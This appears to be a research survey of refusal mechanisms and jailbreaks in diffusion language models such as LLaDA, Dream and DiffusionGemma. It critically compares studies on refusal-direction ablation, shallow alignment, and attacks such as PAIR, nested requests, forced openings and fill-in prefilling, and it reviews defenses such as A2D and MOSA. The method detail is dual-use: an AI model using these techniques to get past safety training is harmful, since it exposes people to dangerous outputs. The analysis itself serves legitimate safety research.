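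Removing one direction nearly eliminated refusal in both LLaDA models, as it had in autoregressive transformers. MMaDA adds little evidence that refusal depends on a single direction. It refused only a quarter of the requests before any removal, and removing candidate directions from almost any layer and position made it less safe, so its refusals may be weak enough for any disturbance to reduce them.

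The same worry applies less to LLaDA, where only candidate directions from certain layers and positions had much effect. But the paper reports no control with a random direction, which was enough to weaken refusal considerably in RWKV-6. The researchers also didn't report adding the direction to make LLaDA refuse harmless requests, which was half of the original evidence in transformers. They didn't score whether the answers stayed on topic either. In one printed example, LLaDA 1.5 responds to a request about hospital records with advice on where to put a fire alarm.

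In further tests on LLaDA, removing the direction only in layers 9 to 24 had most of the full effect, while removing it only in layers 1 to 16 had almost none. Removing it from the prompt's tokens accounted for most of the effect, and removing it from the response's tokens did very little. LLaDA wrote its answers in blocks, with several passes per block. Intervening in the first passes of the first block worked about as well as intervening in the first passes of every block, but intervening only in the last few passes hardly worked. Refusal in LLaDA therefore seems to depend mostly on how the model represents the prompt during the first few passes.

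### Reading refusal before the request

The last column of the table would be impossible to produce for Llama. A chat template puts a few formatting tokens before the user's request, such as the one that marks the start of the user's turn. In an autoregressive transformer like Llama, the attention mask blocks every later position, so the activations at these tokens depend only on the text before them, which is the same whether the user asks for a cake recipe or a poison. The two averages in the refusal-direction formula are therefore equal, and their difference is zero.

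LLaDA has no such mask, so the formatting tokens before the request attend to it, and their activations can differ between harmful and harmless prompts. In all three models the best candidate still came from a token after the request, but candidates from the tokens before it did nearly as well, as the table shows.

LLaDA differs from Llama here because their attention masks differ, and it would do so even if the two models represented harm identically. Not all diffusion models share this property. DiffusionGemma reads its prompt with left-to-right attention, so the difference at those early tokens should be zero, as it should be in Falcon-Mamba, whose recurrence also runs from left to right.

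### Copying a direction into Llama 3

Shnaidman and colleagues also removed LLaDA's best direction from the activations of Llama 3 8B. Refusals and safety ratings did not measurably change. The researchers concluded that the direction is specific to diffusion models and that safety representations depend on architecture.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because they copied the direction without aligning the two activation spaces, and Bosco and Srinivasan found that unaligned directions look unrelated even when a rotation can match them. Let $r$ be Llama's true refusal direction, $v$ the copied one, and $c$ the cosine similarity between them. If an activation has a refusal component of size $a$, so that $h=a\,r$, removing $v$ leaves

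$$\big(h-(h\cdot v)\,v\big)\cdot r = a\,(1-c^2)$$

Both models use 4,096 dimensions, so $c$ is typically around $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, for two unrelated directions. The removal then leaves 99.98 percent of the refusal component.

Copying a refusal direction can fail even between two versions of the same model. Suppose a programmer rotated all of Llama 3's internal vectors and adjusted the weights to compensate. The new version would answer every prompt the same way, but a refusal direction copied from the original would almost certainly not work in it.

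Refusal directions did transfer between languages within LLaDA, which fits this explanation. Both languages pass through the same network, so no alignment between networks was necessary. A direction computed from English prompts reduced the share of answers rated safe on Chinese prompts from 99 to 31 percent, and a Chinese direction reduced it from 100 to 9 percent on English prompts. The Llama 3 test also lacked a positive control, since the researchers do not report removing Llama 3's own refusal direction by the same procedure.

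A better test would map LLaDA's direction into Llama's activation space, using a map fitted to a shared set of prompts, as Bosco and Srinivasan did with their models. The natural place to record activations is the last token before the response, because in Llama only that token has access to the whole prompt. The researchers would then compare the effect of removing the mapped direction with the effects of removing Llama's own direction and a random direction sent through the same map.

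The choice of map would affect what the result means. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) cites a case in which rotations aligned the later layers of separately trained convolutional networks as accurately as general linear maps did. But *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) found rotations much less accurate than linear maps in the middle layers of five language models. Rotations matched held-out activations across models with an accuracy of 0.26 to 0.40, while linear maps fitted to each pair reached 0.56 to 0.67. The rotations were limited to 100 dimensions, which may explain part of the gap.

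LLaDA's best refusal direction came from layer 23 of 32, inside that middle range. A failed rotation would therefore not prove that LLaDA and Llama represent refusal differently. Success with a flexible map would be only weak evidence that they represent it similarly, because such a map can bring even a random direction fairly close to the target's refusal direction.

Layer 23 of LLaDA may not correspond to layer 23 of Llama, either. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) compared 42 ordered pairs of autoregressive transformers and found that a band of neighboring layers in one model gave the best reconstruction of a layer in the other. LLaDA also has more than one direction to transfer. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes directions read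 from the masked positions of the response at several levels of masking, which have no equivalent in Llama.

### Why refusal is shallow in autoregressive models

Even if two models shared a refusal direction, they might turn it into a refusal at different points in a response. In autoregressive models, the opening words do most of the work. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave this pattern the name "shallow safety alignment." They measured how far safety fine-tuning had moved a model from its pretrained version at each token of a harmful answer:

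$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before token $k$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two models give the same probabilities for the next token. Across 330 such answers, $D_k$ was far higher for the first few tokens than for later ones in both Llama 2 and Gemma.

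The opening of an answer could affect whether the rest was harmful, both before and after fine-tuning. The pretrained Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of requests, but to only between 2.1 and 16.4 percent when the researchers started its answers with a refusal phrase. When they started the fine-tuned models' answers with a few harmful tokens, attack success rose from near zero to over 50 percent.

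Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, attribute this to how predictable a refusal becomes once it has begun. The training loss for one token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token, and the derivative of that loss with respect to the token's score before conversion to a probability is $p-1$. If the pretrained model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, training pushes its score up with a strength of 0.98. If the opening then makes a later word 99 percent likely, the push on that word is only 0.01. The model therefore mostly learns to start refusing, and it continues the refusal using what it learned in pretraining.

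The proof assumes that later tokens become almost certain. In the pretrained Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, the researchers found that the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but settled at around 0.5, where the push is still half its maximum. The proof therefore explains why training favors early tokens better than why later ones would barely change. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives another reason for the focus on early tokens. They influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive gradients from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes mainly through its own term.

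An autoregressive model can be vulnerable in the middle of a response as well as at the opening. When Lyu and colleagues placed a short stretch of harmful text partway through a refusal, Llama 2 and Gemma 2 gave harmful answers in more than 75 percent of cases. Training Llama 2 to recover from a harmful opening of 50 tokens cut attack success to 9.0 percent for harmful openings, but only to 22.3 percent for harmful text of the same length at a random point. Training can also target the mid-response weakness directly. When Llama 2 was trained to recover at random points, attack success was 11.0 percent for harmful openings and 3.4 percent for harmful text at a random point.

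Shallowness also depends on the training recipe. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallow, but its method trains a model to assess the request before answering, which spreads the divergence over the assessment. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) bases safety training on the model's reasoning and reports a divergence that stays high throughout. A contrast between LLaDA and Llama 2 might therefore reflect different safety fine-tuning, regardless of any effect of the training objective.

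### Middle tokens and early passes

Lyu and colleagues' explanation suggests that refusal training should reach deeper into LLaDA's responses. Masking often hides the opening of a refusal while the model has to predict a later part, which makes the later words less predictable. But if most refusals follow one stock pattern, a model could predict many of their words from position alone. Two studies of which part of LLaDA's responses is decisive reached opposite conclusions.

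*Where to Start Alignment?* (2025) argues that the middle of a response matters most. Xie, Song and Luo gave LLaDA 100 harmful requests and fixed a short phrase in its response before it started writing, placing the phrase at the 1st, 40th, 80th, 120th or 160th token. GPT-4.1 scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and scores above 3 counted as successful attacks. Attacks succeeded more often when the phrase was placed later. LLaDA often began by agreeing but quickly returned to refusing when the phrase was at the start, whereas with a phrase in the middle it often began with a refusal and then abandoned it.

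In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test and found the reverse. They used Llama-Guard-3 to judge 128-token responses. The table gives the share of harmful requests that led to unsafe answers. "Chat" is the version with instruction and safety training, and "base" is the version without it.

| Model and fixed phrase | No phrase | Token 1 | Token 16 | Token 32 | Token 64 | Token 96 |
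|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA chat, agreement | 1.3% | 93.9% | 71.9% | 51.1% | 38.3% | 29.7% |
| Dream chat, agreement | 1.9% | 74.1% | 31.6% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| LLaDA base, refusal | 86.3% | 7.7% | 16.6% | 35.1% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| Dream base, refusal | 66.5% | 10.9% | 24.6% | 35.8% | 48.6% | 60.4% |

The conclusions conflict, but a difference between the experiments could explain why. Xie and colleagues changed the phrase along with its position. Their phrases at the start expressed agreement, while those in the middle introduced the next step of a procedure. A phrase that presupposes earlier instructions may be harder to reconcile with a refusal. Wang and colleagues used the same phrase at every position, so their result is better evidence about the effect of position. Their phrase both expressed agreement and announced a list of steps, which may be why it worked so well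 at the start, where Xie and colleagues saw LLaDA return to refusing.

The studies also used different requests, judges and response lengths. In a 128-token response, a phrase at token 96 leaves fewer than 32 tokens for harmful content, which probably explains some of the decline in the table. Even at that position, the phrase raised LLaDA's rate from 1.3 to 29.7 percent. Both studies therefore support the weaker claim that text in the middle of a response can override LLaDA's refusal. Lyu and colleagues found the same in autoregressive models, so the effect is not specific to diffusion models.

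Xie and colleagues used their finding to build a defense called middle-token safety alignment (MOSA). It trains LLaDA to place a refusal between tokens 20 and 60 and to end the response there. In tests with eight jailbreaks, the attack success rate was 65.2 to 79.5 percent for the original model, 22.4 to 36.4 percent after the same training aimed at the opening tokens, and 3.8 to 14.3 percent with MOSA. Scores in mathematics, general knowledge and coding fell by at most 2.4 points.

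The comparison with opening-token training is a useful control and shows that target position matters for this method. But MOSA also cuts responses short, and the researchers note that the text after the mid-response refusal often became incoherent, so some of the gain may come from stopping or garbling harmful answers. The researchers also didn't measure how often the trained model refuses harmless requests.

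They targeted the middle because attackers have trouble reaching it. LLaDA can fill in positions in any order, but in practice it writes roughly from left to right. When they tracked 128-token responses over 32 passes, the average position of newly written tokens rose almost in a straight line, so the early passes mostly produce the opening words. An attack that optimizes the prompt to produce a chosen phrase succeeded 33 percent of the time when the target was the first token and 2 percent when it was the 30th.

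Wang and colleagues found that the words "sorry" and "can't", which signal refusal, most often became the model's top prediction within the first 8 percent of passes and the first 2 to 8 percent of positions. This agrees with Shnaidman and colleagues' finding that early interventions matter most. Wang and colleagues call the pattern "shallow-step alignment" and argue that the timing of a word matters separately from its position.

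Their evidence for a separate effect of timing is weaker. In the experiment with fixed phrases, every phrase was present from the first pass, so only position varied. In another experiment, they varied the pass in which they intervened, making the model keep a refusal word if it was the top prediction at some open position. Intervening in early passes lowered the rate of unsafe answers in the base models, but the benefit was mostly gone after pass 8. However, the intervention did nothing when no open position had a refusal word as its top prediction, which may happen more often in later passes. To separate timing from position, a researcher would have to write the same phrase at the same position in different passes.

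The same study suggests that LLaDA often comes close to refusing before it gives an unsafe answer. A refusal word was the top prediction at some point in 98 percent of unsafe responses, but the model kept one in 4.1 percent of unsafe responses and 98 percent of safe ones. Refusal words remained the top prediction for an average of 7.4 consecutive passes in unsafe responses and 21.3 in safe ones. The first figure probably overstates how often the model nearly refused, because the list of refusal words for LLaDA includes "but," "information" and "provide." The researchers had filtered the list against coding problems, where such words may be rare.

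They then changed the writing procedure so that LLaDA keeps a refusal word once its signal has lasted three passes. On 100 requests with a jailbreak designed for diffusion models, unsafe answers fell from 8 to 6 percent. Without the three-pass requirement, 7 percent were unsafe. The difference is one answer, so the experiment doesn't establish that the signal's persistence makes a response safe. The full method lowered the rate from 48 to 36 percent against an attack that repeatedly rewrites its prompt, but the researchers did not test the three-pass requirement separately on that attack.

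## Jailbreaks tried on diffusion models

Many jailbreaks written for autoregressive models push the model to begin its answer as if it had agreed, because it cannot take those words back. LLaDA predicts every remaining blank again at each pass, so it might lean toward agreeing early on and still refuse. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that diffusion models resist such jailbreaks for this reason, and calls the effect a "safety blessing".

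He and colleagues tested LLaDA 1.5 with an attack that uses the model's own gradients to optimize the wording of a prompt. The attack succeeded 16 percent of the time on the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench, a standard test set. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, they cite a rate of about 50 percent from another paper. In LLaDA 1.5's intermediate passes, they often saw words of agreement early on, followed by a refusal in the final text. They also compared models on HarmBench, a larger set of harmful requests, using several attacks that need no access to a model's internals. These attacks succeeded less often on LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream than on GPT-4o, an autoregressive model from OpenAI.

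### The shrinking distance to safety

To explain this, He and colleagues define a distance to safety:

$$D(x_t,S)=1-P(x_t\in S)$$

Here $x_t$ is the response with $t$ passes left and $S$ is the set of safe responses. The distance is 0 if the response is certain to be safe and 1 if it is certain not to be. They then assume that every pass shrinks the distance by some factor $\alpha_t$ below 1:

$$D(x_{t-1},S)\le \alpha_t\,D(x_t,S)$$

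Suppose an attack leaves the distance at 0.8 with three passes left, and the factors for those passes are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5. The distance falls to at most 0.40, then 0.28, then 0.14, so the final response has at least an 86 percent chance of being safe. If the same attack took effect with only the last pass left, the distance could end as high as 0.40. The assumption therefore implies that early interference does less lasting damage than late interference.

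The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends entirely on the assumption, which He and colleagues motivate by analogy with the physics behind diffusion models and do not derive from LLaDA's training. Even if every factor is below 1, safety is not guaranteed, however many passes the model takes. With factors of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, the distance would never drop below 89 percent of its starting value.

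They estimated the distance by sampling responses at each pass and counting those without any phrase from a list that included apologies and the word "illegal". For most attacks, the estimate fell from pass to pass in LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream. Some of that fall may have little to do with safety. Early in the process, LLaDA predicts each blank independently, so a sample will rarely contain a whole refusal phrase even if the model is likely to refuse. Such phrases start to appear intact as the text becomes coherent.

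Counting refusal phrases also misses many harmless answers. When an automated attack rewrote the JailbreakBench requests, 63 percent of LLaDA 1.5's answers contained none of the listed phrases, but GPT-4o judged only 16 percent of all answers harmful, so most of the answers without a listed phrase were harmless by its judgment. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) found a similar problem with a stricter check that looks only at how a response opens. Under one altered sampling procedure, that check counted 53.5 percent of LLaDA's responses to unsafe prompts as refusals, while a trained classifier counted 97.5 percent.

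He and colleagues offer one more piece of evidence for the mechanism. They estimated each factor as the ratio of two successive distances and multiplied the factors together for each attack. The product was close to 1 for the attacks that worked best and well below 1 for the others. But in such a product everything between the first distance and the last cancels out:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{D(x_{t-1},S)}{D(x_t,S)}=\frac{D(x_0,S)}{D(x_T,S)}$$

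If the attacks start from similar distances, the product mostly measures how many final answers lack a refusal phrase, so successful attacks score high on it almost by definition.

A more basic problem with the word "correction" is that LLaDA can change its prediction for a blank but cannot remove a word of agreement already in the text. It can only follow that word with a refusal, which an autoregressive model can also do. In the test with the optimized attack, He and colleagues also made LLaDA 1.5 write strictly from left to right, to make the comparison with autoregressive models fairer. The 16 percent therefore comes from a test without the free writing order that distinguishes diffusion models.

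The order in which the model writes seems to matter little. In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) ran the automated rewriting attack on LLaDA 1.5 with five writing orders. The attack succeeded 72.5 percent of the time when the model wrote from left to right, 70.0 percent when it filled in its most confident predictions first, and 75.0 percent when it filled in blanks at random. If a flexible order protected the model, the attack should have succeeded clearly more often when the model wrote from left to right.

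### One attack, many success rates

LLaDA 1.5 and Llama 3 differ in pretraining data, safety fine-tuning and training objective, and their jailbreak success rates come from different studies. Any of these differences could produce a gap of 34 points. GPT-4o is not matched with the diffusion models in data or safety fine-tuning either. Even a comparison between models trained on the same data would not show whether the training objective caused a gap, since Chang and colleagues found that separate pretraining runs of the same transformer are vulnerable to noticeably different jailbreaks.

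The optimized attack's success rate also depends heavily on how researchers run it. *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (Gan, Cheng et al., 2026) reports success rates for LLaDA 1.5 of 21.0 percent on JailbreakBench and 28.3 percent on HarmBench. *DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie et al., 2025) used prompts from earlier optimization instead of optimizing new ones. These prompts never worked on LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 or Dream, but they worked 27.4 percent of the time on MMaDA.

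The rewriting attack, known as PAIR, gives the widest comparison, because three studies ran it on HarmBench:

| Study | LLaDA | LLaDA 1.5 | Dream | MMaDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 33% | 35% | 2% | – |
| Gan and colleagues | 43.6% | 41.4% | 1.5% | 40.0% |
| Jeung and colleagues | 77.5% | 70.6% | 11.0% | – |

In Gan and colleagues' results, PAIR's success rate is 42 percentage points higher on LLaDA than on Dream, a larger gap than between LLaDA 1.5 and Llama 3. The diffusion objective cannot explain the difference between LLaDA and Dream, because all four diffusion models learned to restore masked text.

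All three studies found Dream much harder to break this way, but they report different failure rates for LLaDA. Response length probably explains part of the difference. A diffusion model of this kind fills a response of preset length. He and colleagues set that length at 128 tokens, while Jeung and colleagues set it at 512, having found that attacks on the standard models succeed more often at greater lengths. A comparison with an autoregressive model, which can end its response at any point, would also have to account for this setting.

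The choice of judge can also affect the measured success rate. One attack places the harmful request inside a larger, harmless-looking task. He and colleagues, using GPT-4o as the judge, found that it succeeded against Dream on JailbreakBench 11 percent of the time, while Gan and colleagues, using Llama Guard 4, found 74 percent. Gan and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. Dream's answers averaged 2.5 and LLaDA's 4.8, so Llama Guard may have counted many mild answers from Dream as successful attacks.

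Dream's low rates partly reflect general caution. In *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, it refused 33 percent of XSTest's harmful-sounding but harmless prompts, more than either LLaDA model. Jeung and colleagues found that LLaDA complied with 55.7 percent of 70 long, similar prompts from OR-Bench, while Dream complied with 14.3 percent. A model that refuses this often will also resist many jailbreaks, whatever its training objective. Dream was also converted from Qwen2.5, so it is a poor test of what diffusion training does on its own.

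MMaDA's low rates have a different cause. Gan and colleagues found that it gave harmful answers to 29.0 percent of HarmBench requests with no jailbreak, and to 0.8 percent with a jailbreak that wraps each request in optimized but readable text. The model probably could not follow the long prompt well enough to produce a useful answer, a weakness that can make a model look robust to elaborate attacks. Strong safety training can hardly explain the lower rate, because the plain requests worked better.

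He and colleagues themselves found a clear exception to the safety blessing. When they nested harmful requests inside a larger task, LLaDA 1.5 gave harmful answers to 87 percent of JailbreakBench requests and 79 percent of HarmBench requests. Dream did so for 33 and 14 percent. Google's Gemini Diffusion, a commercial model, produced unsafe output for 5 of 10 prompts, too small a sample for more than a rough estimate of its failure rate. Nesting comes from an existing attack on autoregressive models, which combines it with rewording. The full attack carries over well to LLaDA, where it succeeded 63 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for rewording alone.

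### Words that are already in place

Masked diffusion models can fill in a response that already contains some words. This is useful for editing and for completing forms or code, but it also makes the models vulnerable because whoever writes the input can decide part of the answer. On harmful requests in this fill-in format, attack success was between 97.9 and 99.2 percent for all four models in Li and colleagues' tests. Rates were lower in the other three studies, which used HarmBench. They were about 83 to 84 percent for LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream in Jeung and colleagues' tests, and 55 to 61 percent for the same models in the other two.

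Within each study, Dream was about as vulnerable as LLaDA. Its caution, which kept PAIR's success rate between 1.5 and 11 percent, gave it almost no protection against these attacks. The training objective may explain this. Both models were trained to predict words that fit the visible text on both sides of a blank, and a refusal does not fit between pieces of a compliant answer. The fixed words stay in place for every later pass, and each new word that agrees with them makes a refusal fit less well.

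Li and colleagues call this "denoising-path dependence". In one experiment, fixing a word of agreement at the start of LLaDA's response raised attack success on plain harmful requests by 76.9 percentage points. In another, they inserted a word of refusal at the same position after different numbers of passes, and later insertions helped less. Because the position stayed the same, this is better evidence that timing has an independent effect than the experiments with phrases fixed from the outset.

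Later passes can also undo a refusal. Wang and colleagues found that refusal words often become the top prediction in LLaDA's unsafe responses but rarely stay, and the same pattern appeared in Dream's. This is the opposite of the change that He and colleagues saw, from early agreement to refusal. Repeated prediction can evidently move a response toward either refusal or compliance, depending on what the model has already kept.

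Diffusion models, like autoregressive models, can be jailbroken by fixing the opening of the response. In Jeung and colleagues' tests, this attack had a success rate of 69.6 percent on LLaDA and 64.0 percent on Dream. Fill-in inputs, which extend the attack, raised those rates by another 13 and 20 percentage points. Both attacks require control over part of the response, which many chat products do not give their users. Developers may find it harder to withhold that control if they offer a diffusion model for editing text.

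Li and colleagues also tested a defense that lets the model correct text it has already written. After LLaDA finishes the first block of its response, the procedure compares the model's activations on the full input with its activations on the harmful request alone. If they differ too much, it blanks out a random part of the block and has the model fill it in again without reusing the same words. Combined with some randomness in which words the model keeps, this cut attack success on fill-in inputs from 98.7 to 51.9 percent for LLaDA and from 99.2 to 6.9 percent for Dream.

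Nearly all of the improvement came from rewriting the block. Without that step, LLaDA's rate went back up to 98.1 percent, while removing the randomness left it at 51.9 percent. A masked model can recover when it is forced to reconsider words it has kept, but ordinary generation never forces it to. The defense also assumes that the defender can separate the harmful request from the text around it, which may be difficult outside a benchmark. DiffusionGemma can replace its earlier choices in ordinary use, so it would be a more natural model to test for the correction that He and colleagues describe.

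### Safe and harmful basins

*Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes these failures using a picture from physics. In this picture, a response moves through a landscape with two basins, one of safe outputs and one of harmful outputs, separated by a barrier. Safety fine-tuning makes responses to harmful requests start in the safe basin, and a jailbreak has to move them across the barrier into the harmful one.

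To locate a response in this landscape, they use the probabilities of 36 words typical of refusal and 32 typical of compliance. For every position that is still blank, they take the logarithm of the ratio between the two totals, and then they add up the results:

$$\Delta E=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{blanks}}\log\frac{P_i(\text{refusal words})}{P_i(\text{compliance words})}$$

If LLaDA gives refusal words a total probability of 8 percent at some position and compliance words 2 percent, that position adds $\log 4$, or about 1.4, to the sum. The response is in the safe basin if the sum is positive and in the harmful basin if it is negative.

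Bach and colleagues tracked this quantity over 128 passes, averaging over 400 prompts for each condition. With plain harmful requests, it stayed positive throughout. This suggests that the models refuse mostly because they lean toward refusal from the start, rather than because later passes correct them. With fill-in inputs, it began near zero and then fell. The fixed words had hidden the nature of the request before the model wrote anything.

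Other attacks leave the starting point unchanged and force harmful words into the response partway through. The models partly recovered when this happened at the first pass, but not when it happened at the eighth. Earlier interference therefore did less damage, which fits He and colleagues' assumption in one respect. But the eighth pass is only 6 percent of the way through, so the period in which the models could recover was very short.

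The landscape also suggests how to detect attacks. A response that crosses the barrier has to change its predictions, and Bach and colleagues derive a minimum for the total change. Let $v_t$ be the squared speed at which the predictions change, in a suitable measure, and suppose that $\Delta E$ falls from $+\delta$ to $-\delta$ between times $t_1$ and $t_2$. Then

$$\int_{t_1}^{t_2} v_t\,dt\;\ge\;\frac{4\delta^2}{(t_2-t_1)\,M\,G^2}$$

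where $M$ is the largest number of blanks during that time and $G$ limits how strongly a change in the predictions at one blank can affect $\Delta E$. The sum has to fall by $2\delta$, which is where the $4\delta^2$ comes from. Doubling the height of the barrier quadruples the minimum, while a slower crossing lowers it.

However, the bound counts only changes in the model's predictions for blanks. The sum also changes when the model fills a blank, because that position drops out. For example, if two blanks contribute $+3$ and $-1$, filling the first changes the sum from $+2$ to $-1$, even if the prediction for the other stays the same. The bound is therefore a reason to watch for sudden changes, but it doesn't guarantee that every attack produces one.

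Before the model writes anything, the ratio of refusal to compliance words distinguishes plain harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90. On fill-in inputs, the same signal scores only 0.15 to 0.23, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it usually rates these inputs as safer than ordinary harmless requests. Bach and colleagues added two signals that measure how fast the predictions change during writing. Together, the three signals detect attacks fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.96 for every attack on LLaDA and Dream in their main comparison. On Dream, removing the signal based on refusal and compliance words lowered the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.41 for one attack that fixes a few words in the response.

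They also weakened the attacks to see whether any version could escape detection and still work, and none did. But they only varied the settings of known attacks, and left attacks optimized against the detector to future work. The initial ratio worked less well on Chinese prompts until they chose new words in Chinese. On LLaDA, the method caught fewer attacks when responses were longer than 128 tokens.

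### Training the model to stop at any position

If fixed words can make a model continue past its opening refusal, safety training could teach it to stop wherever harmful text appears. Jeung and colleagues' any-order training method, A2D, does this by masking a random share of the words in a harmful response and training the model to predict an end-of-text token at every blank. On safe responses, the model learns to restore the original words as usual. The masking rate varies from example to example, so the model practices stopping both when almost all of the harmful response is masked and when almost none of it is.

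Jeung and colleagues first checked whether existing safety training was shallow in diffusion models too. They used Qi and colleagues' divergence measure to compare LLaDA's chat versions with the base model on 150 harmful responses. The divergence was high in the earliest steps and soon fell, whether the models filled in words from left to right, by confidence or at random. After A2D training, LLaDA 1.5's divergence stayed high to the end.

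They then trained three chat models with A2D on 30,000 examples and tested them on HarmBench. The table gives attack success before and after.

| Attack | LLaDA | LLaDA 1.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 14.6% → 2.1% | 12.7% → 5.0% | 0.2% → 0.0% |
| Automated rewriting (PAIR) | 77.5% → 12.3% | 70.6% → 11.3% | 11.0% → 3.8% |
| Request inside a larger task | 56.5% → 16.7% | 58.3% → 22.1% | 41.5% → 9.4% |
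| Fixed opening | 69.6% → 1.9% | 67.7% → 3.8% | 64.0% → 0.0% |
| Fill-in format | 82.9% → 1.3% | 82.7% → 3.5% | 84.4% → 0.0% |
| Average | 60.2% → 6.8% | 58.4% → 9.1% | 40.2% → 2.8% |

The change did not come simply from more safety data. When Jeung and colleagues instead trained the same models to refuse harmful prompts from the same dataset, attack success on fill-in inputs hardly moved, at 79.6 percent for LLaDA, 80.6 percent for LLaDA 1.5 and 85.4 percent for Dream. The choice of the end-of-text token matters less. When the researchers trained the model to predict a common word, a rare word or an unused symbol instead, attack success on these inputs was still only 1.9 to 3.1 percent, though general knowledge suffered more.

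The training did little harm to performance on most other tests. LLaDA's average score fell from 66.6 to 66.2 in general knowledge and from 41.4 to 40.6 in mathematics, but rose from 32.6 to 35.0 in coding. None of the three models refused any of the harmless prompts in XSTest. On the 70 long OR-Bench prompts, LLaDA complied with six fewer than before, LLaDA 1.5 with six more, and Dream with one fewer. Dream still refused most of them, so A2D did not correct its excessive caution.

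After A2D, attacks that put words into the response almost always fail, but placing the harmful request inside a larger task still works on LLaDA 1.5 more than a fifth of the time. That attack disguises the request in the prompt, so the model has to recognize harm behind a harmless description, a problem autoregressive models also face.

### Fewer failures or different ones

The evidence that diffusion models resist jailbreaks better than autoregressive models is weak. It comes from comparisons with Llama 3 and GPT-4o, which are not matched with the diffusion models, and failure rates vary more among diffusion models than between LLaDA 1.5 and Llama 3. Rewriting and nesting attacks often succeed against LLaDA, and the low failure rates of Dream and MMaDA can be explained by factors other than denoising.

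There is better evidence that masked diffusion models have an additional vulnerability to fill-in inputs. Dream and LLaDA differ in origin and in how readily they refuse, but both fail on most of these inputs unless their training addresses the format. Ordinary autoregressive models have no equivalent vulnerability because they only continue from the end of the text. Forced openings, rewriting and nesting work on both kinds of model.

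That is not enough to show that a diffusion model would make an independent checker. An attacker who can only influence the text the checker reads cannot preset words in its response, so the fill-in weakness would rarely matter. The checker would mainly face deceptive prompts and answers, on which the two kinds of model seem most alike. These studies report how often each model fails, but not whether LLaDA and an autoregressive model with the same training data fail on the same requests.

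## Models converted from transformers: Dream, DiffusionGemma and distilled Mamba hybrids

LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch, but pretraining is expensive, so developers often start with the weights of a trained transformer and change either how the model generates text or how it moves information between positions. Dream started from Qwen2.5, DiffusionGemma from Gemma 4, and several recurrent hybrids from Llama or Qwen models. A converted model may inherit its source's knowledge, refusals and weaknesses, so a new architecture doesn't necessarily bring new failures.

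### From Gemma 4 to DiffusionGemma

Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a two-stage conversion of the released chat version of Gemma 4, which has 25.2 billion parameters, 3.8 billion of them active per token. Google had already post-trained that version, so whatever refusal behavior Gemma 4 had was in the weights from the start. The developers kept the transformer and added one small network of 7.8 million parameters, which feeds the model's predictions from one denoising pass into the next.

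The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to restore corrupted text. The training procedure takes a block of 256 tokens, draws a noise level $t$ at random between 0 and 1, and replaces each token with a random one with probability $t$. At $t=0.25$, about 64 of the 256 tokens are wrong. LLaDA's blanks show which words are missing, but DiffusionGemma has to work out for itself which tokens to distrust. The loss is

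$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{256}\log p_\theta\big(x_0^i \mid x_t, z_t, H\big)$$

- $x_0^i$ is the original token at position $i$.
- $x_t$ is the corrupted block.
- $z_t$ carries the model's own predictions from an earlier pass.
- $H$ holds the cached keys and values of the prompt and of any finished blocks.

The sum covers all 256 positions, so the model learns to keep correct tokens and fix wrong ones. Within a block, every position attends to every other. Before this training, Gemma 4 could not denoise text. A moderate amount of training was enough for direct answers, but written reasoning needed much more.

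After the first stage, the model wrote well only when it used many passes. With few passes, it often repeated the same token. To fix this, the second stage combines reinforcement learning with sampler distillation. The model acts as its own teacher by writing answers using many passes. Training raises the reward its answers earn while teaching it to reach the same quality in fewer passes. The average score on a science test and a coding test rose by 10 points, and the number of tokens written per pass rose from 5 to nearly 20. Together, the two stages used less than 10 percent as many tokens as Gemma 4's training.

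Google DeepMind adapted its Gemma 4 data mixture for the reinforcement learning. The report lists helpfulness, mathematics, coding and instruction following as example targets. It doesn't mention safety there, but the list may be incomplete. DiffusionGemma's refusals could therefore come from Gemma 4's weights, from refusal examples in the conversion data, or both.

### Safety results for DiffusionGemma

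Google has published no safety comparison of DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4. The technical report compares them on 20 tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use. None of these tests measures refusal, resistance to jailbreaks or sycophancy, and the report's list of known limitations doesn't mention safety.

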